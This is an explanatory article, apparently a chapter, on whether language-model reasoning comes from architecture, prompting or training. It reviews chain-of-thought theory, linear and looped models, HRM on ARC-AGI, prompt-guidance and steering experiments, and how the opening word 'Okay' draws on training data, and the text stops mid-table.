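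These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a model with such weights will write the useful tokens.

He and colleagues proved that replacing a trained transformer's chain of thought with anything that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler words or a restatement of the question, brings accuracy down to the best that any shallow circuit could achieve on the task. This holds however developers trained the model and whether or not the chain accurately describes the model's reasoning, so even an unfaithful chain can be necessary for higher accuracy.

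One of their tests resembles keeping track of five cards through a series of shuffles. The input is a sequence drawn from 60 possible shuffles, and the answer is the single shuffle with the same overall effect. For long enough sequences, no shallow circuit does better than guessing. Small transformers trained to write out the running result as a chain solved every length tested, up to 128 shuffles, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Transformers trained without a chain solved short sequences, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones. Those with more layers could handle longer sequences before this happened.

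On competition maths, erasing the chain of thought lowered open reasoning models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain. The size of these drops is harder to interpret than the card result, because nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on competition maths, and because a chain often states the answer before it ends, so erasing it removes the answer along with the working. When the researchers kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer.

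### What changes when a network has no attention?

Attention takes a lot of computation, because each new token has to be compared with all the earlier ones. Linear models, of which Mamba is the best known, instead compress the text into a fixed-size memory that they update as each token arrives. The computation per token then stays the same however long the text becomes, but the model has to retrieve earlier details from a compressed record.

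Such designs are hard to compare fairly. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, points out that for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, a common scale in universities, changing only the random seed can move benchmark scores by 2 to 4%. Allen-Zhu therefore trained small networks on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill. The task for reasoning depth, called Depo, is the locker puzzle with up to 375 lockers. The model has to answer without writing any steps, since a chain of thought would turn the puzzle into a series of single lookups. Allen-Zhu trained all the designs on the same data and used each one's best result from four learning rates.

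There was still an unfair difference to remove. Mamba2 has a small built-in component that mixes each token's representation with those of its neighbours, and a standard transformer does not. Allen-Zhu gave every design a version of this component, called a Canon layer after the musical form in which voices overlap:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the list of numbers that represents the token at position t, and h′ₜ is the same list after mixing. The weights w₀ to w₃ are also lists, learned in training, which scale each number separately. The mixing only lets a token pick up information from itself and the three tokens before it. Yet it at least doubled the reasoning depth of transformers, and it took gated linear attention, the simplest of the linear models, from one hop to four. Without its built-in mixing, the more elaborate Mamba2 did no better than plain gated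 linear attention, so much of its apparent advantage had come from that minor part.

With Canon layers in every network, transformers managed 8 hops against 4 for the linear models on one version of Depo, and 16 against 4 on a harder version. The gap is real, but its size partly reflects where the tests stop, because 8 and 16 hops were the longest chains in the two full versions and 4 was the longest in an easier version for weaker models. The linear models stored about 40% more knowledge for their size than transformers and were about as good at following several branches at once, although Mamba2 was somewhat behind at following branches.

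Lack of memory doesn't explain the gap. One Mamba2 network could store about 1.2 million numbers across its 12 layers, while a puzzle with 75 lockers needed fewer than 1,700 bits. Allen-Zhu found that the linear models struggled to reach 99% accuracy even on one or two hops, and that the errors compounded over longer chains. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this difficulty. In the paper's setting, the state-space models analysed need exponentially more width than attention to find an earlier item by its content, but less memory than attention to find one by its position.

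### Does the difference survive on real text?

In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights each from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of web text. Models with and without Canon layers had the same depth and width and trained on the same data in the same order. The linear models also divided their weights the same way and had equally large memories. Allen-Zhu trained every model at two or three learning rates, chosen after a wider search, so that poor settings would not put any design at a disadvantage.

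Canon layers helped transformers at every size tested. At 8 billion weights, the version with them matched the ordinary version's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem-solving, with about 30% fewer training tokens. The transformers with Canon layers also encoded word order differently, so the saving comes from both changes together. It is mainly a saving in training, and gives little evidence about whether the resulting model reasons in a different style.

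The weakness in retrieval also carried over. Allen-Zhu stated five people's birth years, interleaved the statements with unrelated text from Wikipedia, and asked for the first person's year. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time and linear models between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best linear model at the largest size scored 68.2%, while both transformers scored above 97%. The weakness did not show up on standard benchmarks, where the best linear models had a slightly higher average than the transformers.

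No model learned to reason deeply enough for the gap in reasoning depth to appear. The test gave three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the largest transformers did noticeably better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added unrelated text.

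Allen-Zhu takes this as the experiment's failure to separate the designs, and prefers the artificial tasks for that purpose. That is a reasonable reading, but one could also argue that if a trillion tokens of good web text hardly teach two silent hops, a design's capacity for sixteen may rarely matter in use, especially when models can write the hops down. Which reading is right depends on whether better training data would bring out the ability to make silent hops, and nobody has made that comparison at full scale.

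The result also shows that a model's actual ability can fall far below its theoretical limit. A network with 32 layers has more than enough depth for two hops, and the small transformers learned to do many more from suitable examples. The large models lacked training that taught them to do it.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A striking design can also get credit for gains that come from other parts of a system. In June 2025 Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with only 27 million weights. It has a slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module, an arrangement inspired by the brain. Sapient reported that the model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that involve working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

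In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, tested which parts of the system contribute to its performance. HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of puzzles, which is still impressive for its size. The researchers then replaced the planner and worker with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it and it used less computing.

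An outer loop that feeds the predicted grid back in for another attempt made a much bigger difference. Going from one attempt to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit seems to come from refining answers during training. A model trained with up to 16 attempts but allowed only one when tested scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with only one.

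The loop adds sequential steps, so it is arguably part of the architecture too, and the result doesn't clearly favor training over design. But it is strong evidence against the idea that the division between planner and worker produced the reasoning. A later system, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, used a single network with about 7 million weights and reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. It won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

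Neither system reasons about new puzzles as a chatbot might. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model needs an identifying label for each puzzle and works only with labels from its training data. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the smaller model scored zero without the right label, and that 10.75 points of its accuracy came from voting across 1,000 runs, which is part of the scaffold.

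### Reasoning without writing

If written tokens are just a way to add steps of computation, a network could perhaps add those steps internally. Looped transformers do this by passing the text's internal representation through the same layers several times before producing a token. Researchers call this latent reasoning because the intermediate results stay inside the network as numbers. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds it mixed.

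The most useful comparison in their review comes from Saunshi and colleagues, who trained a 12-layer network that ran twice and another with 24 separate layers, so that both applied 24 layers to each token. Both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped network scored 34.3 on maths word problems, against 29.3 for the ordinary one, but was worse at predicting text. Loops of 8, 6 and 4 layers, repeated to reach the same total, differed from the ordinary network by −0.9, +0.5 and −4.5 points. Looping can therefore help with reasoning, but its effect did not vary regularly with the size of the loop.

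More loops also bring diminishing returns. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights, scored 58.5% on a test of everyday inference with 8 loops, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. In a separate speed test, it produced 726 tokens a second with 8 loops and 201 with 32. A fixed number of loops is still a fixed number of steps, so the limit that He and colleagues describe applies to these models too, unless the number of loops grows with the problem.

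The main objection to looping is that the computation used for a second loop could be used for a bigger network instead. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Loop the Loopies!* that their Loopie models, the larger of which has 20 billion weights, substantially outperform ordinary transformers trained with the same computing budget. They matched the budgets by measured training time. They estimate that the larger Loopie does about 42% more calculation per token than the ordinary model they matched it to, and makes up the time by using the hardware more efficiently. Matching by training time is sensible for a company paying for hardware, but it provides weaker evidence that looping makes better use of each calculation.

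Adding loops to a model after training seems to do much less. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, gave looped and unlooped copies of the same models identical further training. At 0.8 billion weights, the loop raised accuracy on maths from 44.2% to 48.3%. At 4 and 9 billion, it brought no significant gain, although there was plenty of room for improvement. They also tried a simple rule that cuts off the reasoning shortly before the token limit, so that the model always has room to answer. The rule alone raised the small unlooped model's accuracy from 44% to 54%, more than the loop had. With the rule applied to both copies, the loop added only 2.5 points once the unlooped copy could use the same amount of computation.

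### Can reasoning move from one design to another?

If a trained model's way of reasoning stayed the same when the architecture changed, the architecture could hardly be its source. The distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 are only weak evidence for this, because the teacher and the students are all transformers. Distilling a transformer into a Mamba-type network and comparing how the two models reason would be a better test.

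A model's abilities can survive conversion into a looped network, but Sukthanker and Cameron note that every successful conversion so far has needed tens of billions of tokens of further training. One project used 60 to 84 billion tokens to convert Qwen3-1.7B. The converted model beat an unlooped copy given the same extra training, but still trailed a larger base model. These studies measured accuracy, however, and a model could keep its accuracy but lose its teacher's habit of checking, or keep the habit but give worse answers.

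Training can also make a large difference within a single looped design. Le and colleagues describe an experiment on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped reasoning model, that compared two ways of using rewards in reinforcement learning. When the reward shaped the predictions at every loop instead of only the last, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from 71.6% to 86.0%, without requiring a change in the number of layers or loops.

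### Which parts of a profile can design explain?

Of the marks of mature reasoning, architecture most affects sustained multi-step reasoning and consistency. Multi-step reasoning requires space for intermediate results, and in a standard transformer most of that space is the text itself. Such a model can look hasty simply because it had no room to write, and whether it uses the room it has depends on its training and on any instruction to reason step by step. Consistency requires the model to retrieve what it wrote earlier. If a linear model contradicts something it wrote 500 tokens ago, its architecture could plausibly be the cause, and telling it to be consistent may not help much if it can't retrieve the earlier text.

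Self-checking also requires access to earlier steps, but a network that can review its work won't necessarily do so. The theorem about polynomial time covers procedures that check every line and procedures that never check anything, and transformers of the same design can carry out either with different weights. Behavior can also change while the weights stay the same, since starting the reply with "Okay" was enough to get the base model Olmo-3-7B to reason. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B have nearly the same profile despite their different designs. Neither case rules out some influence of design on habits, but both are hard to explain if design is the main cause.

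Looped models could make the question harder to study, because a profile based on labelled sentences counts only the checks that a model writes down. A network that did some of its checking in internal loops would appear less careful than one that wrote out every check, even if it caught the same errors.

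## What can a prompt change when the weights stay fixed?

A prompt can get a model to write out intermediate steps, though it can't add layers to the network. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked examples in the prompt, with the steps written out, and the largest model they tested went from about 18% to 57% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A few months later, another team got large gains by adding one sentence, "Let's think step by step." Small models mostly didn't benefit. They wrote fluent steps that didn't reach the right answer, so even in these early results, how much the prompt helped depended on the model.

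### Why the instruction lost value

Models of that period usually answered immediately unless the prompt told them to work step by step. Developers have since trained many models to write out steps by default, so the instruction is often redundant. Researchers at the Wharton School reported in 2025 that telling reasoning models to think step by step made them slower, with little or no gain in accuracy.

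The steps themselves still help a great deal. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the GSM8K problems with two prompts, asking them to answer directly without explanations in one and to think step by step in the other.

| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Told to answer directly | Told to reason in steps | Difference |
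|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 59.7 | +51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 61.1 | +26.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4 | 78.1 | +69.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2 | 92.7 | +74.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 79.3 | +54.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 | 96.1 | +49.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 36.8 | 77.4 | +40.6 |

These gains come from comparing a prompt that forbids explanation with one that demands it, so they roughly measure how much written reasoning helps on these problems, not the effect of adding an instruction to a neutral prompt. For a reasoning model such as the last one in the table, "think step by step" could add 40 points over a prompt that suppresses reasoning and almost nothing over one that doesn't. A prompt's effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompt it was compared with.

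In the same experiment, all six ordinary models became less accurate on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, when they reasoned in steps. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, fell from 41.9% to 19.7%. He and colleagues suggest that GPQA depends less on multi-step reasoning, but a limit on response length is a more likely explanation. Several of the models averaged around 500 tokens per response with very little variation, which suggests a cap of about 512, and most scores fell below the 25% that guessing would give. The distilled reasoning model averaged more than 3,500 tokens on the same test, and its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 42.9%.

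### A plan taken from successful reasoning

A more ambitious instruction would tell the model which steps to take and in what order. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) tried to find a good order by studying successful reasoning.

They began with 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science. Four are properties that sound reasoning maintains throughout, such as consistency. Five are controls, such as choosing a strategy or judging whether the current approach is working. Seven are ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or time, and twelve are operations, such as verifying a step, splitting a problem into parts or backtracking. GPT-4.1 scored each element as absent, partly present or present in each record of reasoning, or trace.

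Most of the 192,212 model traces come from 16 text models that all worked on the same 10,597 problems. The 1,346 human traces come from people who thought aloud while working on 30 problems written for the study. Fifteen of the models also attempted each of those 30 problems once, so the direct comparison between people and models uses only 450 model traces.

On the shared problems, the models used every element that people used, and most of them more often. People showed more awareness of the situation and of their own limits. The most revealing difference was that people's reasoning tended to be much less coherent when their answer was wrong, while models' reasoning was only slightly less coherent. People's coherence score was 1.02 out of 2 for wrong answers, compared with 1.81 for right ones. For models, the gap was only 0.18. Models also checked their work much less on ill-structured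 problems, which have unclear goals and no fixed procedure, but people checked about as much as they did on other problems.

To find the order of steps that goes with success, Li and colleagues turned each trace into a graph, with links to show that one element follows, contains or runs parallel to another. They scored elements and links by normalised pointwise mutual information, which in its standard form is

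NPMI(x) = log[P(x, success) ÷ (P(x) × P(success))] ÷ −log P(x, success)

Here P(x) is how often x occurs, and P(x, success) is how often x occurs in a trace that ends in a correct answer. The score is above zero when x and success occur together more often than they would by chance. The researchers started from the opening element with the highest score and followed the highest-scoring links until they had seven elements or ran out of links with positive scores.

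For algorithmic and diagnosis problems, this successful pattern began with picking out the relevant facts. In their typical pattern, the models skipped that stage and immediately worked forward towards a solution. Working forward was the first element in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on diagnosis problems.

The guidance prompt comes directly from the successful pattern for each type of problem. A program writes out the pattern's elements and links as a line of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turns that line and a definition of the problem type into plain English instructions, which go before the question. For a dilemma, the instructions are to identify the values in conflict, then think of ways to resolve the conflict, then trace what follows from each.

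Li and colleagues tried the guidance on 15 models and 11 types of problem, with 50 problems for each combination.

| Change in accuracy with guidance (percentage points) | All problem types | Well-structured | Ill-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weakest models | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |
| Five middle models | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Five strongest models | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 |

On ill-structured problems, the strongest models gained 9.7 points and the weakest hardly changed. The weakest models lost 3.6 points across all problem types, so that loss is not directly comparable with the 9.7-point gain.

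### Why this is an interaction

If guidance helped every model equally, the strong and weak groups would gain about the same number of points. Instead, the strong group's gain was 8.9 points higher on ill-structured problems (9.7 versus 0.8) and also 8.9 points higher across all types (5.3 versus −3.6). If the errors in the two groups are independent, the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 2.7 points for the first difference and 1.3 for the second. The prompt's effect therefore can't be given as a number of points without specifying the model.

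The models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 into Qwen networks are easier to compare, because they share a teacher and differ mainly in size. On ill-structured problems, guidance changed their accuracy by −10.7 points at 1.5 billion weights, −20.7 at 7 billion, +2.7 at 14 billion and +10.0 at 32 billion. On well-structured problems, the changes at the same sizes were +2.7, +2.0, +4.0 and +0.7, with no obvious trend, so the effect of the prompt depends on the task as well as the model.

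General ability doesn't fully explain the gains either. Olmo-3-7B-Think was one of the five weakest models, yet it gained 6.7 points overall, more than the average for the strongest group. The larger Olmo-3-32B-Think was in the middle group and gained 9.1 points, the most of all 15 models. Something about how the Olmo-3 models learned to reason may make them unusually responsive to a plan.

The researchers' choice of problems could have produced a false interaction. The model had originally answered half of them correctly and half incorrectly. On a second attempt, even without guidance, a strong model will tend to fix many of its errors and lose few of its successes, and a weak model may do the reverse. These changes could be mistaken for effects of guidance if the first attempts served as the baseline, but then the baseline would have been 50% for every group. The strong group's unguided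 accuracy was 59.0%, which suggests that the researchers ran the unguided condition again. A fresh baseline removes this problem, although gains on this selected set may not match gains in ordinary use.

The largest gain, 18.8 points for the strongest models on dilemmas, is also the least reliable because dilemmas have no answer key. GPT-4.1 judged each response against a reference answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the guidance, so some of the improvement might come from organising the answer as Claude would. But the interaction between guidance and model strength doesn't depend on dilemmas. On well-structured problems, where most answers are verifiable, the strong group also gained, while the weak group lost accuracy.

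It is less clear which feature of the guidance helped, because the comparison was only with no guidance. A detailed plan with its steps in a different order might have worked just as well. It is also unclear from the accuracy figures why the weaker models got worse. Li and colleagues think that following a plan while solving a problem was too demanding for them. That is plausible, but the models may also have ignored much of the plan and been distracted by the extra text. The reasoning models that Kwon and colleagues tested disregarded most instructions about their reasoning. Labelling the guided traces the same way as the original ones would show whether the guidance changed the models' reasoning profiles or only their scores.

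### Giving each operation its own call

A smaller model might do better with one instruction at a time. Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025), in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, gave models four "tools" that they could call at any point. One analyses the question, one recalls similar solved problems, one checks the current answer for errors, and one finds where the reasoning went wrong and suggests another approach. Each call runs a fresh copy of the same model with its own prompt and adds the result to the main line of reasoning.

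A test on 50 maths problems compared the tools with a plain question and with a single prompt that lists eight operations in a fixed order, from restating the problem to verifying the solution.

| Accuracy (%) | Plain question | Eight-step prompt | Cognitive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.6 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9 | 47.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.8 | 66.0 | 80.0 |

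The eight-step prompt raised the scores of both larger models and lowered those of both smaller ones. The losses were less than one problem in 50, so it is safer to say only that the smaller models didn't benefit. The tools helped all four models. On three harder sets of maths problems, the tools again helped the larger models more. They added an average of 2.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, and 6.1 for the smaller Llama and 17.4 for the larger.

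Ebouky and colleagues take this as support for the view that pre-training gives models a latent ability to reason, which modular prompts can bring out without reinforcement learning. In their most striking comparison, GPT-4.1's score on the AIME, a demanding school maths competition, rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, close to the 44.6% scored by OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. The test set has only 30 problems, so the gain is equivalent to five more correct answers.

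The experiment shows that a model with fixed weights can score much higher than it does when simply asked the question. But all of these models had gone through post-training, so the ability might have come from there. The tools are also partly a scaffold, since software runs the separate calls and returns the results, and they use more computation than a single answer. A fair comparison would give the same model an equal number of extra calls and no special instructions. The large gain for Llama 3.3 70B may also be partly due to a low baseline, because when simply asked the question it scored only four points higher than a model about a ninth of its size.

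### Five styles of prompt

In *StyleBench*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the best style of reasoning depends on model size. They ran 15 open models, with 270 million to 120 billion weights, on five tasks. Besides ordinary chain of thought, they tried chain of draft and sketch of thought, which put the steps in shorthand. They also tried tree of thought, which explores several branches, and algorithm of thought, which is supposed to search and backtrack.

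The two search styles had a clear advantage only in models with more than 15 billion weights, and only on hard problems such as the AIME and the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers. Plain chain of thought was best on grade-school maths in all three size groups. Sketch of thought was best on a test of logic.

Two worked examples illustrate the differences by size. The first is to make 24 from the numbers 2, 2, 7 and 10. The second is a competition problem about counting divisors, whose answer is 589.

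| Styles that gave a correct answer, out of five | Game of 24 | Divisor problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 7B | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen 32B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 72B | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 4 |

The row for the 32-billion-weight model shows an answer of 588 to the divisor problem under all five reasoning styles. Subtracting one divisor too many gives 588, which is an easy mistake, and none of the styles led the model to correct it, though two problems are too few to establish a trend.

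The counts for the Game of 24 differ from those in *StyleBench*, which gives the smallest Qwen model an 80% success rate on this puzzle for answering four times that no solution exists. The puzzle does have a solution, (10 ÷ 2 + 7) × 2, and the largest Qwen model found it twice.

Other features of the benchmark make its comparisons hard to trust in detail. The sample prompts for all five styles, including those meant to be brief, end by asking the model to solve the problem step by step and show all its work. The algorithm-of-thought prompt asks for a forward analysis and a backward check, but not for a search. Models had only 512 tokens for three tasks and 2,048 for the other two, which puts long styles at a disadvantage. GPT-OSS-120B gave no final answer to the Game of 24 under four of the five styles, and it may have run out of tokens.

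Some of the size effect probably comes from formatting. The best style for medium-sized models scored barely 6% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test where guessing among five options would score 20%. Elsewhere, Guo and colleagues report scores of 73–81% on that test for one model with 7 billion weights. A score so far below chance suggests that the scoring software couldn't read many of the answers, and the researchers report that smaller models often ignored the requested format. *StyleBench*'s general finding that complex prompts need capable models agrees with the guidance experiment but adds only modest support.

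### What an instruction does inside the model

He and colleagues also examined what changes inside a network when it is prompted to reason. The internal state at any layer is a long list of numbers, most of which have no clear meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates this list into features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable.

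The researchers ran 1,000 maths questions with the direct prompt and with the step-by-step prompt, and picked out the features whose activity at the first generated token differed most. They then kept the direct prompt and increased the activity of the most promising features themselves:

new activity = old activity + α × the feature's average size

The constant α sets the strength of the push, which was applied only while the model produced its first token.

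Steering a single feature in Llama 3.3 70B raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 46.7% to 88.8%, even though the prompt still told it to answer without explanations. The step-by-step prompt reached 96.1%, but used an average of 268 tokens instead of 53. In Gemma 3 12B, steering ten features raised accuracy from 18.2% to 70.9%, well short of the 92.7% reached with the step-by-step prompt. In the Qwen models, steering triggered reasoning even though the prompt included the command that turns thinking off.

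The feature doesn't seem to depend on the words "step by step". Prompts that told Llama 3.1 8B to think, to explain how it got the answer or to solve the problem carefully activated it at least about as strongly as that phrase did. He and colleagues also wrote an imitation prompt that asked the model to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Next", but without any calculation or reasoning. It activated the feature even less than the direct prompt did. This is good evidence that the feature isn't a detector of step-by-step phrasing, but weaker evidence that it carries out reasoning, because the imitation prompt also told the model not to reason, and the feature may respond to that instruction.

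The push seems to start the reasoning more than sustain it. In one example, the most likely first tokens without the push were the beginnings of answers, such as "$" and "16". With the push, the most likely first token was "Let". A reply that starts with "Let" tends to continue as a worked solution, much as replies starting with "Okay" did for Olmo-3-7B. Applying the push to one feature even slightly later had little effect, and once the model was reasoning, that feature's activity had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right. Forcing the reply to start with "Let" without changing the feature would show how much of the gain comes from the opening alone.

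The researchers also suppressed 25 of these features in Qwen3-4B while it followed the step-by-step prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, though the responses became slightly longer. General damage to the network could explain the drop, and suppressing 25 unrelated features to a similar degree would help to rule that out. Even so, the experiments together make it likely that an instruction to reason mostly selects a way of responding that the weights already contain.

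### How far could the best prompt go?

Attention gives each token a weighted average of information from the tokens it can see, with weights that add up to 100%. Suppose a word in a question gives 60% of its attention to one earlier word, 30% to another and 10% to a third. If an instruction placed before the question attracts half the attention, the three words keep 30%, 15% and 5%. The instruction has added information and diluted the rest, but the first word still gets twice as much as the second. In symbols,

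new output = λ × (information from the instruction) + (1 − λ) × (old output)

where λ is the share of attention that the instruction attracts. Changing the weights of the network, by contrast, could make the third word the most important.

Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues argued in 2023 that prefix-tuning can bring out and combine skills a model already has, but may fail to teach it a task that needs a new pattern of attention. Prefix-tuning searches for the best numbers to put in front of a text at every layer of the network, rather than choosing words. The limit also applies to ordinary prompts, because a prefix could use any numbers that a prompt produces inside the network.

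The exact version covers a single attention layer and assumes that the instruction leaves the internal representation of the question unchanged. Neither condition holds beyond the first layer of a deep network, because that layer mixes information from the instruction into every later word. The second layer then compares altered representations, and the relative attention it gives them can change. In 2024 the same team proved that a transformer with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function given the right prefix. But the proof chooses the weights for that purpose, allows very long prefixes, and lets them contain numbers that might not match any words.

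The two results are compatible because the effect of a prompt depends on the model's weights. Nobody knows the limit of what a prompt can achieve with a commercial model. Neither result accounts for the text that a prompt leads a model to write, which can change the later computation far more than the prompt alone could.

### Can a prompt install metacognition?

Some enthusiasts make much stronger claims. In December 2025, the inventor of a "protocol stack" of prompts reported on an online forum that it induced metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) without changing the architecture. The prompts make a model examine its assumptions, look for contradictions and judge its draft before replying, and one part is seven declarations in Latin. In informal sessions with Grok-4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4 and a Llama model, the inventor noticed more mid-response corrections, more refusals and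 perhaps three to five times as many admissions of uncertainty.

This is less surprising than the words "without any change of architecture" suggest. No prompt changes a network's architecture, and all four models had been through extensive training that could have taught them to correct themselves and express doubt. If a model shows these behaviours when prompted to, that is good evidence that it can produce them, but not that the prompt created the ability.

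The inventor openly acknowledged the weaknesses of the evidence and asked others to try to refute it. There were about 28 sessions with each model, no systematic runs without the protocol, and no blind ratings. Grok-4's enthusiastic description of what the protocol felt like can't make up for these weaknesses, because the model wrote it with the protocol and the conversation about it in its context window.

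A useful test would give the same models the same tasks with no protocol, with the protocol, with an equally long text that doesn't ask for self-examination, and with the protocol's requests in plain English without the Latin. Raters should not know which prompt produced each response. Some tasks would also need known answers, because a model that writes "I'm not sure" five times as often has become better at judging its own work only if it does so mainly when it is wrong.

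## How does training decide what a prompt can bring out?

The base model Olmo-3-7B solved far more maths problems when its reply began with "Okay", although the word isn't an instruction to reason. This effect comes largely from the model's training data. In October 2026, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reported experiments that varied both the training text and the words in the context window, so they bear directly on how the two interact.

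### The opening and the continuation

The method divides a reply into an opening, here one or two tokens, and a continuation. The probability that a model writes both is

p(opening | question) × p(continuation | question, opening)

where the bar means "given". Suppose a model chooses a good opening 10% of the time and is then right 80% of the time, but is right only 40% of the time after any other opening. Its overall accuracy is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%. Training that made it choose the good opening every time would raise this to 80% without improving anything the model does afterwards.

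To study the second factor alone, the researchers wrote the opening themselves and let the model continue, which is known as prefilling. They found good openings without an answer key. A search first listed 20 openings that the model was likely to write unaided. The model then answered 30 maths problems 16 times with each opening, and the researchers measured how much the 16 answers disagreed:

H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

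Here p(a) is the share of replies that ended in answer a. H is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they split evenly between two. The researchers chose the opening with the lowest average H. A model's answers can all agree and still be wrong, but when the researchers later tested 500 openings against the correct answers, the one they had chosen was within 1.1 percentage points of the best.

The chosen opening for Olmo-3-7B was a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", and for Qwen3-14B it was "Alright" followed by a comma. The comparison below includes versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, most of them easier than those on the AIME.

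| Accuracy (%) | Base model | Base model with opening | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |

On MATH-500, two fixed tokens improved performance about as much as reinforcement learning did. On the AIME, the tokens gave Olmo only about half the improvement that reinforcement learning did. They matched reinforcement learning for Qwen3-14B, but that model had been trained for only 300 steps, on problems easier than the AIME.

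The opening also raised the share of Olmo's replies with a checking phrase, such as "let me verify", from 50% to 98%, and the share with a sign of backtracking, such as "wait", from 48% to 100%. After reinforcement learning, the shares were 94% and 99%. These figures only measure how many replies contained such phrases, whether or not the checks were useful.

The researchers ran an automated prompt optimiser, which had access to the correct answers, once on each model. For Olmo, it selected an explicit instruction as the opening, "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67.0% on MATH-500, 11 points below "Okay". Random pairs of tokens scored between 27% and 42%, so an arbitrary fixed opening doesn't help.

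### Longer replies are not the whole explanation

With the opening "Okay", Olmo's average reply grew from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. The extra length alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, even though each written token gives a transformer another pass of computation. Some other openings led to replies about twice as long as those with "Okay" but scored below the model with no opening.

The researchers also graded the replies after cutting them all off at the same length. From 1,000 tokens onward, replies that began with "Okay" were more accurate than those without it, and they matched the reinforcement-learned model's accuracy at roughly half that model's token limit. In another comparison, the model answered several times without the opening, and the researchers took the most common answer. It needed nine replies, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match a single reply that began with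 "Okay".

The position of "Okay" also mattered. Accuracy was 69–71% when it began the first or second paragraph, but only 23–30% when it began any of the next four, compared with 38% without it. This fits the steering experiments of He, Xiong and colleagues, in which a push towards reasoning had to come at the first token.

### Editing the training data

About 83% of the written-out reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data begin with "Okay". Mid-training is a late stage of base-model training that uses more selective text. To test whether pairing "Okay" with reasoning gives the word its effect, the researchers trained the pre-mid-training model three times, each time on 10 billion tokens in the same order and with the same random seed.

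The first run used the original text. The second replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The third kept that change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers, so that "Okay" introduced a question. Testing each of the first two runs with two openings gives a two-by-two table.

| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | Reply opens with "Okay" | Reply opens with "Chicken" |
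|---|---|---|
| Original training text | 31.9 | 2.4 |
| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | 38.3 | 37.2 |

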